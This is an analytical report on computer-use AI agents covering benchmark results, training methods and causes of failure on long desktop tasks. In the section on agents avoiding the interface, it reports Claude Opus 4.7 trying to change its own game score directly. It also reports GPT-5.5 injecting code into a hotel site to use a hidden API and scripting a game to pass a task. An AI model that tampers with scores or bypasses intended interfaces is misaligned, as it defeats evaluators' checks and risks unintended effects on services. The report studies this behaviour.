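Performance also depends on the harness. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the WeaveBench tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. An agent's difficulty with a tool may therefore come from how the harness describes it.

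### Is clicking a stopgap?

Some researchers and companies expect software makers to provide interfaces designed for agents, leaving little need for clicking. *ASIL* (2026) argues that coding agents became powerful because they can read a project's files, run commands and check the results. It proposes building a similar interface for ordinary programs from their file formats, scripting features and APIs. Shepard and Salimans accept that screen control reaches more programs, but consider APIs more practical for high-volume business work because they need less computing. Zapier's business depends on connecting programs through APIs, so it benefits if companies agree.

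One argument for clicking is that many programs will never have a complete API. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a Microsoft Research comparison found API agents more stable and efficient, but screen agents can operate almost any program with a visible interface. The maker of an old accounting program may no longer exist to add an API, and the owner of a closed platform may not want to give outside agents one. An employee may have a login for a supplier's website but no right to an API key.

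Visual work is another reason for an agent to keep using the screen. A script can move a picture on a slide to an exact position, but the agent may need to see the slide to know whether the picture covers a caption. Dialog boxes and drawings can contain information that no API provides.

*GUI vs. CLI* compares agents that use the screen with agents that use commands. The screen agents had trouble acting reliably through long jobs, while the command agents lacked functions for some of the work. Better models can make screen agents more reliable, but someone has to write the functions that command agents lack.

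Agents can succeed about as often by clicking as by calling an API when both offer the same functions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same models identical operations through a screen and through an API. The tasks included finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in a video. The models' scores with the two methods were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and were higher with the screen on two. The tasks were unusual and used software written for the experiment, so the results don't show that an agent would do equally well either way in a real accounting program. Aggarwal and Welleck expect the two methods may still differ in efficiency.

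Clicking will probably become less common in popular business software, where a company can write one connector and use it millions of times. It will likely last longer in rarely used programs, where a connector may cost more than it saves. How quickly agents move from clicking to connectors will depend on software makers' decisions as well as on better models.

### Are agents avoiding the interface?

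Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents often score well by going around the interface because they are bad at using it. To book a hotel suite in one *OSWorld 2.0* task, GPT-5.5 inserted its own code into the web page, found the site's internal API and sent the reservation there. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to directly change its score in a game.

The company says this wastes computing power, since a person would find it easier to fill in the form than to work out how the website communicates with its server. It can also cause side effects, because the site's designers didn't expect anyone to use the site that way. This is consistent with Reflex's finding that APIs are cheaper, because Reflex gave its agent a documented API, while the hotel agent had to discover one that the site didn't offer to users.

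Steelman Labs is developing its own model for fast control of the screen, so it has a commercial interest in showing that current agents are bad at this. WeaveBench offers some independent support. Li and colleagues examined 1,735 failed runs by three leading models. In 17.6% of them, the main problem was that the agent had fabricated an image instead of capturing the real program. But errors in locating things on the screen accounted for less than 4% of the failures, so poor clicking was probably not the main reason.

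Steelman Labs also says agents bypassed most *OSWorld 2.0* tasks instead of solving them as intended. *OSWorld 2.0* itself reports a lower count, with GPT-5.5 bypassing the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45. Most of Opus 4.7's cases involved changing system settings, and only three involved hidden APIs. GPT-5.5 relied on code far more than Opus 4.7 did, yet the two models completed about the same share of tasks in these runs, 13% and 14%.

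More recent results also count against the claim that strong agents avoid the screen because they can't use it. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark where agents can use the screen or bypass it, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of four models and also the largest share of screen calls. It used 49.5% of its calls to look at the screen and 23.4% to act on it. The near-perfect scores on Artificial Analysis' browser-only office tasks also suggest that strong agents can use the screen.

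The criticism is stronger for screens that change quickly. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple tasks that require normal reaction times and control of the mouse. People complete more than 95% of them, and models do much worse. The hotel website in *OSWorld 2.0* also has a pop-up that keeps moving while the model decides what to do, so the close button is somewhere else by the time the model clicks.

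## How are models trained to operate software, and why was that harder?

Developers usually teach a model to operate software in three stages. The model learns to find things on a screen, then imitates recordings of people at work, and finally practises on virtual machines, where its reward depends on a check of the result. This was harder than training search agents, which could learn from the vast amount of text on the web. Few recordings on the web show exactly where a person clicked and why, and practising on a desktop is slow. Some of the gains of 2025 and 2026 came from producing recordings and practice tasks in bulk.

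### Learning to point

Each example for the first stage consists of a screenshot, a description such as "the bold button" and the element's position. The model predicts a position, and training moves its predictions closer to the correct one. Such examples are fairly easy to produce, because an accessibility tree already lists the names and positions of the elements on a screen. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 189,000 examples this way for a family of open models.

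*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a hard test of whether models can point to the right element in screenshots of professional software. People with at least five years' experience of a program took screenshots during their normal work, drew a box around one element and wrote a matching instruction, such as "delete file or folder". The test has 1,581 instructions and covers 23 programs, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, as well as three operating systems. A model passes if the point it gives falls inside the box.

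The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2% in an earlier test that used cropped images. On a 4K screen, 0.07% is a square about 76 pixels wide. One early model, UGround, could only take images up to 1,344 pixels wide, and shrinking a 4K screenshot to fit would leave that square about 27 pixels wide.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | Early 2025 |
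| OS-Atlas-7B, guided by GPT-4o | 48.1% | Early 2025 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 60.8% | 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos | 87.3% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | September 2026 |

The 18.9% score was the best of any single model when the test appeared. In the second row, GPT-4o guessed which part of the window held the target, and OS-Atlas searched an enlarged crop of that part. This more than doubled the score without further training, so the size of the image accounted for much of the difficulty. The last three scores come from OpenAI, which ran the test without tools.

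Training models to point also came to require less data. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reports a score of 52.8% after training on 18,500 examples, compared with about 10 million for UGround. This comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because it started from a model already trained on interfaces. The same method added 11.9 points when applied to a general model that had scored 26.8%.

A model can be good at locating items on a screen and still be poor at completing tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model from Alibaba, scored 39.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate items, while a small OpenCUA model trained on recordings of whole tasks scored 23.7%. On OSWorld-Verified, the general model completed 3.9% of the tasks and the OpenCUA model completed 23%.

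### Recording people at work

Annotators made these recordings on their own computers by installing a program that saved screen video, mouse movements, keystrokes and accessibility trees. They chose their own tasks, using applications and websites from a list of about 200.

A typical task produced thousands of raw events, which a script merged into actions such as a click or a typed phrase. The script paired each click with the screen as it looked before the mouse began to move, because in a later frame the pointer would already be on the correct button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

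The collection has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each. It took six months and cost about $32,000, or less than $1.50 per task, so cost alone can't have stopped large companies from collecting recordings like these. But annotators finished about ten tasks an hour, and only 13% of the tasks involved professional knowledge. Recording expert work that takes an hour or longer would cost far more. Such work also rarely becomes public because, as *OSWorld 2.0* points out, it often involves sensitive data and private tools.

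Training a model to imitate actions alone barely worked. After training on 27,000 recordings, a model completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning behind each step, including what had changed on the screen and whether the last action had worked. A small model trained on the same number of recordings with this reasoning added completed 18.5%.

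Claude also looked for mistakes in the recordings. Training skipped the wrong steps but kept the later reasoning that noticed and corrected them.

The largest OpenCUA model has 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It averaged 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified over three runs, compared with 5.0% for the model it started from. This version learned from 8,000 attempts by an agent built on OpenAI's o3 as well as from human recordings, so the recordings don't account for the whole gain.

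### Inferring actions from video

YouTube has many screen recordings of people using software, but the videos come without a log of clicks and keystrokes. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained two models to reconstruct that log. The first marks when a click, drag, scroll or keystroke happens. The second estimates where the click landed or what the person typed. GPT-5 then writes a short reason for each step. This produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 tutorials.

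Many of the inferred actions are wrong. In test recordings, the first model found 70% of all actions but only 8% of single key presses, which often change little on the screen. People who checked 500 of the second model's estimates judged 66% plausible.

The noisy steps helped all the same. The table shows how a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did on OSWorld-Verified after different training.

| Training | Limit of 20 steps | Limit of 50 steps |
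|---|---|---|
| Human recordings only | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Videos, then human recordings | 14.1% | 15.8% |

Before either kind of training, the model scored 4.5%. With half of the videos it reached 13.3% at the 50-step limit, so the second half added less than the first. The model was weak to begin with, and one that already completes most of the tasks might learn much less from tutorials.

Training on video also requires paid recordings. The first model needed 154 hours of OpenCUA's screen video with matching logs to learn what a click looks like.

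### From imitation to practice in UI-TARS-2

A recording of a person doing a task doesn't show the situations a model gets into by making mistakes. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained to handle those situations through live corrections and practice.

ByteDance trained its general model Seed1.6 further on tutorials, existing trajectories and new recordings of annotators thinking aloud as they worked. Some annotators were experts, and others were novices learning an unfamiliar program. ByteDance had first tried to add the reasons for their actions afterwards, but found the annotators' thoughts nearly impossible to reconstruct. OpenCUA's results suggest that reasons written afterwards by a model can still be useful, even if they aren't what the person was thinking.

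For the imitation stage, the latest version of the model proposed each action on a live machine and an annotator accepted or replaced it, so the corrections covered the model's own mistakes.

The model then practised on three kinds of task through reinforcement learning, each with its own source of reward:

- **Browser games.** A script reads the score or level from the running game.
- **Research questions.** The agent has to find the answer by looking at web pages, and another model compares it with the known answer.
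- **General tasks on 690 websites.** These have no checker, so UI-TARS-2 itself judges whether an attempt succeeded, based on the text of the attempt and the last five screenshots.

ByteDance trained separate versions of the model and combined them by taking a weighted average of their parameters, because training on everything at once would have been unstable and too expensive. It then used the finished model's good attempts as imitation data for the next round.

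| Test | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| 15 browser games (human score = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

The model practiced mostly in a browser, but its scores on desktops and phones rose too, so some of what it learned carried over. The previous version, UI-TARS-1.5, had scored 42.5% on OSWorld, which means practice accounts for nearly all of the new version's improvement on that test.

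### The cost of ten successes

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a task. To see ten successes, it needs on average

10 / 0.02 = 500 attempts

At 30 minutes each, these 500 attempts take 250 hours, or more than ten days on one virtual machine. But 500 is only the average, and a developer who wants to be 95% sure of ten successes has to allow for about 780 attempts, or 390 hours. A thousand such tasks would take 250,000 hours on average.

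A long task could plausibly take half an hour. UI-TARS-2 took about four seconds per round of looking and acting, so it would complete about 450 rounds in that time.

Developers shorten the wait by running many machines at once. ByteDance had several thousand virtual machines in 2025. *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough for tens of thousands of practice environments at a time.

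More machines don't make the failures more informative. Qwen-CUA's training compares a group of attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward r(i), the algorithm strengthens or weakens the actions in that attempt according to

A(i) = (r(i) − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. At a 2% success rate, this happens to 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of groups.

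Alibaba therefore tries each task eight times and keeps it only if the current model succeeds at least once but not every time. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a similar method that tracks the model's ability on each task and devotes most attempts to tasks at the limit of that ability. Imitation also reduces the time practice takes. If it raises the success rate from 2% to 20%, ten successes take 25 hours instead of 250.

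The reward also doesn't show which actions mattered. When an attempt succeeds after 300 actions, the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the pointless clicks along with the useful ones. Some checkers give partial credit, which makes the reward somewhat more informative.

### Resets and checkers

Every attempt at a task has to start from the same state, but developers can't reset a real account. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that logins and request limits prevent developers from controlling a live site with a program.

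Each task also needs its own checker, because code that looks for a bold heading in a document can't verify that an agent has cropped a photo correctly. An expert takes hours to write one task by hand, including its starting files and checker.

A model can act as the judge instead, as UI-TARS-2 did for general web tasks. ByteDance tested this judge on 300 attempts that people had labelled. It scored 83.8 on F1, which reflects both wrongly passed failures and missed successes, and it passed too many failures. ByteDance still found no substantial sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge, and suggests that even a failed attempt contains many correct steps worth rewarding. But Wang and colleagues argue in *CUA-Gym* that errors by such judges make training unstable. UI-TARS-2's gains show that an imperfect judge can be good enough for training, at least for fairly short web tasks.

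### Generated tasks and programs

Wang and colleagues wanted exact checkers without the hours of expert work, so they had coding agents write the tasks. For a task such as labeling every email from a particular sender, one agent builds two copies of the mailbox, one before the work and one after it. A second agent writes the checker from the task and the two mailboxes, without access to the first agent's code. The checker has to tell the two mailboxes apart. When one agent does both jobs, its checker tends to test for the steps the agent took to build the finished mailbox instead of what the user asked for.

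Other models then vote on the quality of each task, and a trial run confirms that an agent can solve it. The result is 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications. Coding agents also wrote the web applications. Developers can load any starting data into them, inspect the data after an attempt and reset it.

Wang and colleagues trained two open Qwen3.5 models on about 11,000 of the tasks:

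| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| 397 billion parameters | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

Both models first imitated successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This left the smaller one at about 53%, slightly below where it had started, so its later gain came from practice. More tasks also helped. In runs with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set gave the best results, and performance in that run had not levelled off.

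Wang and colleagues also argue that a greater variety of programs brings gains that more data can't replace. The evidence is thin. Moving from 10 to 80 programs with the same amount of data helped modestly, and doubling the data across the 80 programs helped more, but they didn't test twice the data on the original 10.

Generated tasks have limits. The imitation websites leave out logins, network delays and rare server errors. When XLANG Lab tried having a model propose tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*, the results had unrealistic files, shallow workflows made of unrelated steps, and loopholes in the scoring. Trained annotators ended up producing about 90% of the benchmark. Generated tasks may therefore be better for teaching short skills than long jobs.

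The supply of checkable tasks has grown quickly anyway. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 30,000 of them on one open platform. Its desktops imitate those in OSWorld but don't need a virtual machine, so each attempt is much cheaper to run.

| System | Date | Practice | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 2025 | None, imitation only | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-2 | September 2025 | Web tasks and games | 47.5% |
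| CUA-Gym, larger model | May 2026 | About 11,000 generated tasks | 72.6% |
| SCALECUA | July 2026 | Nearly 3,000 generated tasks | 68.7% |
| Qwen-CUA | August 2026 | Pool of about 40,000 tasks | 86.2% |

The larger CUA-Gym model scored 25 points higher than UI-TARS-2, but practice explains only a small part of the difference. The model it was built from already scored 62.2%, while UI-TARS-2 scored 43.0% when practice began. General models had improved a great deal in those eight months, perhaps partly because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3.5 on similar work.

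The same is true of Qwen-CUA. In its last round, practice raised the score on held-out tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%. Overall, the model scored 13 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than Qwen3.7, an earlier Alibaba model. Between rounds, Alibaba collected new demonstrations of the tasks the model still failed and of the kinds of software it was worst at.

### Competing explanations for the lag

One explanation is that training data is scarce. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang and colleagues call the bottleneck "structural rather than algorithmic". A maths problem for training needs only a question and an answer, but a desktop task needs an instruction, a machine in the right state and a way to check the result. Lu and colleagues also blame a shortage of data, but they mean recordings of people using computers. This explanation has the best experimental support, because both teams kept the model and method the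 same, added data and got better results. It has been tested less on long professional jobs, where recordings are rarest and generated tasks are weakest.

Xie and colleagues attributed many of the failures on the first OSWorld to poor pointing, and Li and colleagues found the same weakness when models used professional software. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro then rose from 18.9% to 92.7% in under two years, so pointing no longer holds the best models back much. Scores on short desktop tasks rose over the same period, as we would expect if poor pointing had been a real obstacle. Models still misread values, which caused many of the errors that Artificial Analysis found in office files. But weak perception can't explain why models that pass more than 80% of short tasks finish less than half of the long ones.

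The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* lists late and infrequent rewards among the main obstacles, along with scarce data and machines that crash. *SCALECUA* names both scarce data and inefficient practice. Practice still produced gains of four to ten points, so sparse rewards slowed progress but did not stop it. Sparse rewards should matter most on long tasks, where models succeed least often. Qwen-CUA fully completed only 18.5% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which fits this explanation. But *OSWorld 2.0* attributes such failures to models losing track of requirements and skipping checks. Both explanations could be right, because a model that rarely finishes a long task gets little reward for careful checking.

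These three explanations are hard to separate. A generated task supplies both data and a reward, and a model that points more accurately succeeds more often, so it receives a reward more often.

Computer use may have lagged because AI companies put more effort into code and mathematics, where checking is easier and the tasks are already text. None of these papers argues this. Anthropic released a computer-use feature in 2024 and OpenAI released its Operator agent in 2025, so neither company ignored the skill. Spending rose as companies went from thousands of practice machines to tens of thousands, and scores rose with it. This could have happened because neglect had been the problem, or because companies had been waiting until they had enough tasks to make the machines worth buying. Telling the two apart would require yearly figures on how the companies divided their computing power between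 coding and computer use.

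## Why do agents fail long jobs whose steps they can do?

A long job gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the whole job. But the error rate per step explains only some of the failures. Agents also overlook facts that the instruction doesn't mention, keep working from information that has since changed, and stop without checking the result. Better harnesses prevent some of these failures. They help least when the model has misunderstood the task, because a checker that uses the same model tends to misunderstand it in the same way.

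### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share e of its steps, independently each time, and any uncorrected mistake fails the job. If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of getting through n steps is

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With mistakes in 1% of steps, the formula gives:

| Mistakes repaired | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
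| Half | 86% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 74% |

Runs on the original OSWorld average about 30 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on *OSWorld 2.0* when it sent one action at a time. An agent can make some mistakes and still finish a long job if it notices and repairs them. Repairing nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

Real results don't fit the assumption of independent errors. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% on tasks with about 27 checks each. If it had passed each check with a probability of 54.8%, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 27 would have been

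0.548²⁷ ≈ 0.00000009

or about one in eleven million. It actually completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its failures must therefore cluster, with full marks on a fifth of the tasks and an average of about 43% on the rest. One misread rule can cost an agent several checks at once, and some tasks need an ability the model lacks, such as following a video as it plays. Slightly more accurate clicks would help little with either.

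### Completion by task length

Two people estimated how long a skilled user would need for each task in the benchmark. The table shows binary completion by estimated time, with a limit of 500 steps.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
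| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Longer tasks are clearly harder, but success doesn't fall at the steady rate that compounding errors would produce. If GPT-5.5 finishes 24% of half-hour jobs and every further half hour is equally risky, it should finish about 6% of one-hour jobs and 0.3% of two-hour jobs. But it finished 17% of the tasks that take around two hours, and its success rate fell steeply only on longer tasks. The scores of zero are also uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would have about a one in six chance of finishing none of 17 tasks.

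*OSWorld 2.0* labels 90 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs as cases where the model stopped while work remained, while something was still uncertain or before it had checked the result properly. It labels only one as short of steps or time. GPT-5.5 used 95 of its 500 steps on average, and its completion rate was about the same with a limit of 150. Opus 4.7 ran short of steps or time more often, in 26 runs, but it also stopped early or without enough checking in 86.

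Short tasks can be hard for other reasons. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. A task counted as hard if five models' average partial score on it was below 30%. Two of the five were weak models that averaged about 22% on the whole benchmark, so a task could count as hard even when the best models did fairly well on it. The benchmark's designers point to things that people do without effort, such as closing a pop-up that moves or seeing whether an edited video looks right.

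### Ten kinds of difficulty

The designers tagged each task with the difficulties it contains, often several at once. The last two columns show partial scores.

| Difficulty | What the agent has to do | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sources | Match a receipt to a bank record | 46 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Visual precision | Place or measure something exactly | 45 | 51.2% | 43.9% |
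| Hidden state | Find a fact the instruction omits, such as an employee number in an old form | 43 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| Many items | Keep dozens of records correct | 43 | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| Conflicting sources | Decide which of two records to trust | 39 | 51.4% | 48.0% |
| Media editing | Edit images, sound, video or 3D models | 30 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Tutorials | Apply a guide or video to new material | 22 | 37.5% | 43.2% |
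| Changing conditions | Revise the work when a message changes the rules | 10 | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Moving screens | Click something that moves after the screenshot | 6 | 57.8% | 36.1% |
| Missing information | Notice a gap and ask the user | 6 | 43.1% | 52.0% |

A low score on tagged tasks doesn't show that the tagged difficulty caused it. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore also labels what happened in each run of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, separately for every difficulty in the task:

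- **Handled.** The agent met the difficulty and dealt with it. Opus 4.7 got past a moving pop-up on a hotel site and reached the checkout.
- **Blocked.** The agent met the difficulty and failed because of it. MiniMax M3 had to collect the CVs of a list of applicants and delivered only one of the files.
- **Untested.** The agent never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason or found a way around it. GPT-5.5 passed a task built on Chrome's dinosaur game by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. Nobody can tell from this run whether it could have played from screenshots.

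*OSWorld 2.0* concludes from these labels that agents are weakest at four things: recovering hidden state, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between sources and keeping up with changing conditions. The paper's table contradicts its further claim that these difficulties have the lowest scores. Both models scored within about four points of their overall averages of roughly 49% on all four, while GPT-5.5 did worst on tutorials and Opus 4.7 on moving screens. Only the labels support the conclusion, and they involve more judgement than the scores.

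In one purchase-order task, the rules change while the agent works. The manager's budget rules are in a team chat at the start. Later, one message grants an exception for a camera, and another raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will correctly apply rules that are out of date. To get the form right, an agent has to notice each new message and work out which finished rows are now wrong.

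Agents seldom go back in this way. *OSWorld 2.0* divides the runs into windows of five steps and classifies the agent's activity in each. Interpreting the screen took 15.5% of the windows, working out how tools behave took 13.8%, and verification took 9.8%. Recovering from errors took less than 7% for every model. That figure measures the share of effort spent on recovery, not the share of errors repaired, so it can't be used as r in the formula above. The agents left most tasks unfinished, so they had plenty to repair, and a lack of mistakes doesn't explain the low figure.

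### A masked video, from the first mistake to the score

One run in the paper's appendix shows how an early mistake can persist to the end. A user who is afraid of spiders asks an agent to cover every spider in a 19-second video game clip in black, leaving the rest of the picture and the clip's length unchanged. The spiders are large monsters that change position and pose over 1,158 frames.

Opus 4.7 soon switched from the video editor Shotcut to ffmpeg, a video program that takes typed commands. It confirmed the clip's length and frame rate, extracted frames at regular intervals and looked at them to find the spiders. Then it wrote a script that drew 14 black boxes, each over a fixed area for a set period.

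The plan was sensible, but the agent had estimated the spiders' positions by eye from low-resolution frames. About 8.5 seconds into the clip, it put the box on the right when the spider was on the left, so it scored nothing for that check. Between five and seven seconds, when several spiders appear together, the agent played safe with boxes that covered about 30% of the picture, and it lost marks for hiding things that weren't spiders.

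The agent confirmed that the new video had the right length and number of frames, but these checks could not reveal a black rectangle in the wrong place. If the agent had looked at the finished frame at 8.5 seconds, it would have seen an uncovered spider beside the rectangle. The run scored 0.69, which counts as a failure under binary completion.

Opus 4.7's attempt at the reimbursement claim went wrong more gradually. It read the account codes at step 9, found the employee number in an old report at step 139 and compared the charges with the bank's records at step 249. It started filling in the new report's header at step 290 and submitted the claim at step 492, eight steps before the limit. By then, it had lost some details, so the claim gave the wrong location for the daily allowance and was missing a few attached images. It scored 0.76.

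### Does clicking still cause failures?

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents no longer fail because of "basic GUI control or coding". Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their audit of mis-scored runs. They traced each of 122 genuine failures to the earliest error that caused it, and found more errors in planning and verification than in finding and operating controls.

*OSWorld-Pro*, from a team at NVIDIA, partly disagrees. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on its 305 tasks and 83.4% on OSWorld. The tasks are new, so the lower score isn't a stricter grading of the same work. The average task needs 3.45 programs and has 9.2 subgoals, most of which the agent can't attempt until it has finished earlier ones. Twenty-five annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours on 67,264 labels. They marked which of the 2,814 subgoals each step aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible,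 and whether the step advanced or completed it.

People labelled existing runs, and the team used those labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge scored the models, counting a task as complete if the agent achieved every subgoal that people considered possible. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, two percentage points ahead of Opus 5.

Failures also cluster in these results. Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the possible subgoals and finished 75.7% of the tasks. At 9.2 subgoals per task, it would have finished only about 24% if its successes had been independent. Clustering is expected here because an agent that fails one subgoal often can't reach the next.

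Step-by-step labels make it possible to compare kinds of action. The table shows how often each kind made progress towards a subgoal.

| Model | Clicking | Dragging and moving | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
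| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

For the leading models, clicking is no longer a major weakness, but dragging still is. MiniMax M3 has trouble even with clicks. In one run, it kept missing the X when it tried to close a window. It scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on *OSWorld-Pro*, and 10.1% on the tasks that use unfamiliar versions of Linux. A model can therefore score well on ordinary Ubuntu tasks even if its basic skills are weak.

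The percentages probably understate how accurately the models click, because a click can hit its target and still achieve nothing. They also depend on the judge's least reliable decisions, which are about whether a step made progress. The judge's F1 score on these was 74.7, compared with 94.1 for a second human annotator. The large gaps between models are more trustworthy than differences of a few points.

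*OSWorld 2.0* also has some evidence against its own conclusion. According to its labels, Opus 4.7 had trouble reading or locating things on the screen in 46% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did in 20%. The label covers misread text and layouts as well as missed clicks. It doesn't mean that the trouble caused the failure, but perception still matters on long jobs.

*OSWorld-Pro* also found wasted effort in successful runs. Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 gave up after 9.5 steps on average, Claude Sonnet 5 after 39.8 and MiniMax M3 after 80.7. On a long job with a step limit, an agent that keeps trying an impossible subgoal uses up steps it may need later.

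### Reminders and notes

One remedy is a harness that tracks information the model would otherwise lose. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from a team at Huawei, describes a harness that repeats the main facts of the task before every reply. It also counts the remaining screen actions and reminds the model to save after six edits in the same window. If an identical action keeps failing in the same way, the harness first suggests a change of approach and later blocks the action. It keeps only the last three screenshots in the model's context, so that old ones don't crowd out the instruction.

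With Opus 5, this harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, about ten points above Anthropic's agent with the same model. Better tracking can't explain the whole gap, because the harness can also run code and only screen actions count towards its limit of 100. Its instructions include about two dozen working rules, most of which the team wrote after seeing an agent fail. If those failures happened on the benchmark's tasks, the rules will help less on other tasks.

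The team tested the tracking separately on the 93 tasks that involve several programs. Without the reminders, the score fell from 89.5% to 82.9% when the agent kept only the latest screenshot, and to 84.0% when it kept every screenshot. Keeping all the screenshots therefore raised the score by only about one point. The team ran each version once, and both versions changed the number of screenshots as well as removing the reminders, so the effect of the reminders alone is unknown.

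*Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a related problem, "behavioral state decay", in which a fact is still in the agent's history but no longer influences what it does. The paper proposes adding a second agent that keeps notes and inserts one when it is likely to affect the next decision. This raised success rates for several models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Neither test requires an agent to operate a screen.

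When a model fills up its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness usually summarises older work. Each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a memory feature to its Codex harness that lets the model instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much it helps.

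### Checking before finishing

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate checker on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The harness, built at Salesforce, lets the main agent work on files and application data through code and hands visual work to a helper. When the main agent declares the task finished, a new agent, the checker, inspects the machine. The checker gets the user's instruction but not the main agent's plan or report, so a confident report can't mislead it. The main agent has to fix any fault the checker finds, for up to three rounds.

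Opus 4.8 completed 26.9% of the tasks with this harness and 20.6% with the benchmark's own. Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

| Version of the harness | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| No separate checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| No saved plan or summaries of old work | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |

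Working on the underlying data made the largest difference. The plan and summaries added about six completed tasks and the checker about four, but chance could account for part of differences this small. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the complete harness scored only about one point more than the ordinary one, as expected if it helps mainly by stopping errors from building up.

In one task, the checker found that the agent had saved only eight of 14 calendar events. In another, the checker worked out 40 customer statuses from the sources and found that one came from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email, corrected the status and completed the task.

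Only six of the 28 tasks the checker sent back ended with full marks. It eventually approved 68 of the 76 tasks that reached it and still ended with errors. It was good at noticing a missing file or an unsaved change, but when it interpreted the same sources in the same way as the main agent, it reached the same wrong answer. It repaired far fewer than nine in ten mistakes, the rate that would rescue a 300-step job.

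Yang and colleagues also looked for the main cause of failure in each of the 79 unfinished tasks. In 38, the agent reasoned badly or misread the instruction. In 14, the checker approved work with a fault it should have been able to find. Another 22 involved sound, video, fast interaction or an ambiguous request, and five remained unexplained. Direct access to the data removed many perception errors, which left reasoning as the largest cause.

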